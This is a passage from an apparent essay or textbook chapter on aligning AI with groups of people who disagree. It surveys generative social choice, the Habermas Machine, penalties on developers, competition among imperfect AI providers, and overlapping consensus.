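The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose one resident prefers a park to a car park and a library to a gym, and another has the opposite preferences. The first resident's preferences imply that a park and a library together are better than a car park and a gym, and the second's imply the reverse. Neither conclusion contradicts any single preference of the other resident, so either can belong to a middle ground. George and Ozaki use a case of this form to prove that there can be several, mutually contradictory middle grounds. Each contains one resident's overall verdict, which the other would reject, so the term "middle ground" overstates how much they agree.

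There may also be no middle ground. This can happen if two people each care about only one feature, and a different one, because everything that follows from one person's preferences may then contradict the other's. A computer can quickly check whether a middle ground exists if people rank features one at a time, such as children first, then adults, then dogs. If people can also add features together, such as to count all humans, even checking whether a set of preferences is consistent is NP-complete.

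George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not settle the decision either. In the accident, the agreed statement concerns a group without dogs, which isn't one of the two groups that need rescuing. A middle ground is more useful when someone can still create new options, because it shows where they might find support.

### Letting a language model write the options

An ordinary vote covers only the options on the ballot. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the Brexit referendum, in which voters couldn't choose an intermediate arrangement even if it would have had more support. They use a language model to write new statements and to predict, from what each person has written, how well a statement would express that person's view. The public constitution for Claude, by contrast, came from statements that participants submitted.

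Their method produces a short list of statements, which may conflict. With 100 people and five statements, it works as follows:

1. The model looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly. It tries to make the lowest of those 20 ratings as high as possible.
2. The method matches those 20 people to the statement and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

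If the model did both jobs perfectly, then whenever one statement would satisfy every member of a group of 20 to some level, at least one member would get a statement that satisfied them to at least that level. In the first round that matched anyone from the group, all 20 were still available, so the method could have chosen the statement that would satisfy them all. It would have chosen a different one only if that statement satisfied everyone matched to it, including at least one of the 20, to at least the same level.

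Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They collected the opinions of 100 US residents, used a language model to distill them into five statements, and matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a strong result on such a divisive subject, but it measures only how well each person's assigned statement represented them. Five statements can represent almost everyone even if no single policy is acceptable to all. Asking the model for one statement to suit all 100 people would have produced what Fish and colleagues call a lowest common denominator.

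In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow for a model that makes mistakes. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. The new method also gives each view space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would be misleading. In four tests on drug reviews and an online policy debate, the method beat four alternatives on user satisfaction and proportionality.

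### The Habermas Machine

Writing one statement that a whole group will endorse is harder. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built a system to write such statements, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

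Each group member privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winners from the predicted rankings. The members then ranked a few of the statements themselves and criticised the one that came first. The machine used their criticisms to write revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

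To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 six-person groups a mediator, trained the mediators briefly, and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism.

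In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which they gave the machine the criticisms for some of the revised statements but not for others. People ranked the statements written with their criticisms above those written without them.

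Members' positions also moved closer together after AI mediation, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. Support for the majority's position grew. However, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that.

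But the participants were endorsing a text, and a text can win support by avoiding the question that divides people. A group split over the voting age could agree on a call for better civics lessons, which wouldn't help a parliament decide whether to change the voting age. If a developer trained repeatedly on such statements alone, the positions they left out would disappear, as they do in any training loop that keeps only shared favourites.

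Other critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself never argued for steering discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Habermolt* (2026) notes the practical limit that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, even though the AI speeds up the mediator's work.

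The 2026 assessment, which several of the machine's designers helped to write, accepts that people can't see how a language model arrived at a statement and that this can undermine its legitimacy. It proposes building fairness into the parts of the system that people can inspect. For example, the voting rule is separate from the language models, so designers could change it to give minorities more influence. Although people can see which rule is used, someone still has to choose it.

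### Changing what the developer gains

Sometimes a good output already exists, but the developer earns more from a different one. Korinek and Balwit argue that developers often have little reason to take into account the harm they do to others, so society has to give them a reason through informal norms, laws or taxes.

In an invented example, a navigation company can recommend three routes across a town. Values are in pence per trip, and the public's total is the drivers' gain minus the residents' loss.

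| Route | Developer's gain | Drivers' gain | Residents' loss | Public's total | Developer's gain after a penalty equal to the residents' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a quiet street | **5** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Main road | 4 | 3 | 0 | **3** | **4** |
| Long detour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the developer prefers the shortcut and the public prefers the main road. If the developer has to pay for the residents' loss, it prefers the main road too. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, as long as the developer always has to pay it. If inspectors caught only one shortcut in four, the penalty would have to be above 4.

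Economists usually recommend a penalty equal to the harm, but this doesn't always create a shared optimum. In the blood-test example, the slow answer leaves patients 2 points below their best outcome. Subtracting 2 from the advertising developer's 4 leaves 2, which is still more than the 1 it gets from the answer with a question for the doctor. If each point that the public loses costs the developer $t$ points, the developer maximises

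$$r_D(x) - t\,\big[\max_y r_P(y) - r_P(x)\big].$$

At $t = 1$, this is the combined reward minus a constant, so the developer chooses the slow answer, which has the highest total. The developer's favourite enters the public's preferred set only when $t$ is above 1.5.

Korinek and Balwit might accept the result at $t = 1$, since social alignment can leave some harm in place. They also note that a government can give the revenue from a tax to the people harmed. Each patient would then receive compensation worth 2 points and be as well off as with a quick answer, and the developer would still be better off. Compensation could be reasonable for a few wasted minutes, but few people would accept it for a delay in urgent treatment. Korinek and Balwit suggest banning uses that society considers too harmful.

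Informal norms can also change what a developer gains, for instance when employees refuse to build something or customers stop buying it. Korinek and Balwit consider these norms underrated but think they work best among people in a community. Such norms affect companies only through the people who work there, so laws are still necessary.

They also want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, instead of relying entirely on the companies that run them. This can make violations easier to detect. For example, it is easier to find out whether loan decisions are biased when an algorithm makes them than it was when individual loan officers did.

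Every penalty depends on someone measuring the harm. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments like those governments require before building a road or an airport. Traffic on a quiet street is fairly easy to count, but to penalise slow medical answers, a regulator would have to know how much the delay harms patients and whether it was avoidable.

### Competition among imperfect providers

Users may be able to do well even if no provider fully shares their goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but also its own company's drugs. Suppose three companies make one drug each, and each company's system adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug. Averaged across the three systems, every drug gains 0.1, so the average values rank the drugs as the doctor would.

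More generally, their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's own:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

Here $u$ is the user's utility, $U_i$ is provider $i$'s utility, $a$ is the user's action, and $y$ is the state of the world. The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, $c$ is any constant, and utilities run from 0 to 1. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them.

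In one version of the model, each provider commits to how its system will behave, and the user tries them all and signs up with the one that is best for her. Collina and colleagues prove that once no provider can gain by changing its system, the user's expected utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

Suppose she did worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering a perfectly aligned system. If none of them wants to, each must get at least as much utility from the current outcome as from the one that system would produce, so the weighted average of their utilities must also be at least as high. Apart from the constant, that average differs from the user's utility by at most $\varepsilon$ at each of the two outcomes, so she can't be losing more than $2\varepsilon$.

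The providers in this model care about what the user ends up doing, whether or not she uses their system. This assumption fits drug companies, which gain whenever a doctor prescribes their drug. It fits less well for a chatbot company that earns money only from its own users' attention.

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable weights are likely to exist. For ethical judgements, the "user" was a language model told to act as an ordinary person with common sense and rate 1,000 moral scenarios. The "providers" were the same model given 100 rewordings of that instruction. The best weighted combination of providers had about 52 per cent less error than the best single provider. For films, the user's utility was real people's average ratings, and combining 100 simulated providers reduced the error by 71 to 75 per cent. A simple average of the film providers did worse than the best single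 one, so the improvement depended on choosing the weights well.

The film result is more convincing than the ethics result, because in the ethics test the user and the providers were the same model. But both tests measured the average squared error, and the theorem depends on the largest error in any situation, which could be much bigger. Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider helped her significantly.

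Real markets may have too few providers for errors to cancel by chance. If every provider tries to match the user's utility and makes only random errors, a large enough number of them will satisfy the condition. But with ten actions, ten states of the world and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the paper's formula requires 415 independent providers for us to be 95 per cent sure that the condition holds. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, though only a handful of companies build the leading models.

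Competition does not correct a bias that all providers share. Suppose they all sell advertising by the minute, so each provider's utility equals the user's plus 0.3 for slow answers. Every weighted average then includes the same 0.3, however many such providers join the market. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.15, so the user could lose up to 0.3. No provider would have a reason to offer quicker answers, because they would all prefer the current outcome. A single provider without the bias would restore the guarantee, because the weighted average could put all its weight on that provider.

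A shared bias can come from human raters as well as from advertising. If raters reward agreement, every developer who trains on their ratings may end up with a flattering model. A bias that raised the value of every answer equally would be harmless, because the constant $c$ cancels it.

The theorem also covers only one user, or many users with the same utility. Collina and colleagues leave open whether one market could serve people who want different things. The theorem doesn't protect anyone outside the conversation either. The manager who wants to avoid hiring women might find a provider willing to help him, and the applicants would have no say in which provider he uses.

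### Agreeing on principles for different reasons

People who want different outputs may still accept the same rules. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people agree on principles for a particular purpose, each for their own moral or religious reasons. For example, some support human rights because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have proved a good way to promote welfare.

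Gabriel applies the idea to AI as one way to choose principles fairly. He considers human rights a promising basis because people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

Agreement on a rule can create a shared optimum without changing anyone's rewards. Suppose patients, doctors and the advertising developer all accept that a medical chatbot must not hold back an answer it already has. Their reasons differ: patients want to understand their situation, doctors see a professional duty and the developer wants to avoid lawsuits. The rule excludes the slow answer and the warm reply that never answers. Of the two replies that remain, the developer prefers the answer with a question for the doctor, which is also one of the public's favourites.

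One objection is that people often agree on a principle only because it is vague. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues, who compared 84 AI ethics documents and found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different documents. Two people could both endorse "fairness" and then oppose each other on almost every decision, if one thinks it requires only an unbiased procedure and the other thinks it also governs who profits from AI.

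A consensus can also favour those who already have power. Private companies wrote the largest share of the 84 documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. A principle may therefore look uncontroversial only because nobody asked the people it would harm.

Gabriel replies that these documents don't yet amount to an overlapping consensus. A real one would have to include many cultures, give guidance in concrete cases and keep people's support after they had seen the principles in practice. He also discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. They would probably reject large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, because they might turn out to be poor.

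This is a good defence of the ideal, but it leaves few principles that a developer could use today. The most widely supported human rights, such as protection from violence, rule out some terrible actions but give little guidance on most chatbot replies. Rights to healthcare or education would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

### Many systems governed by different communities

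In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that shared goals hold a society together. In their view, people live together despite deep disagreement because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflicts. Trying to align everyone could do more harm than good if it means one group imposes its values on the others.

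One proposal is to judge AI by whether it behaves appropriately for its setting. A fantasy game can include violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten, and a comedy-writing assistant shouldn't talk like a search engine. This standard favours having many systems, with different communities deciding how each should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues also recommend letting communities customise their systems and having many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one.

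Giving each community its own system makes a shared optimum easier to find, because each one has to suit only its developer and that community, and smaller groups usually agree on more. But a system can serve its own community in ways that harm other people.

Suppose two neighbouring towns each run a navigation assistant that can send drivers through the other town's quiet streets. Doing this gives a town 2 units of benefit and does 3 units of harm to the other. Each town gains by doing it whatever the other does, but if both do it, each ends up 1 unit worse off than if neither had. Both would therefore benefit from a common rule against it.

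If only one town has a useful shortcut, that town gets all the traffic and the other has no reason to accept a rule. A regional government could impose a rule, or the town with the shortcut could pay the other to keep its drivers away. Laukkonen and colleagues include dispute resolution among the institutions that decentralised oversight would need, but a body that settles disputes between communities needs authority over all the communities involved.

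Rules for effects that cross borders need agreement from the most people. Korinek and Balwit think nearly everyone in the world would agree on a few matters, such as avoiding human extinction and keeping humans involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. It would be much harder to agree on whether one country's chatbot may try to persuade another country's voters.
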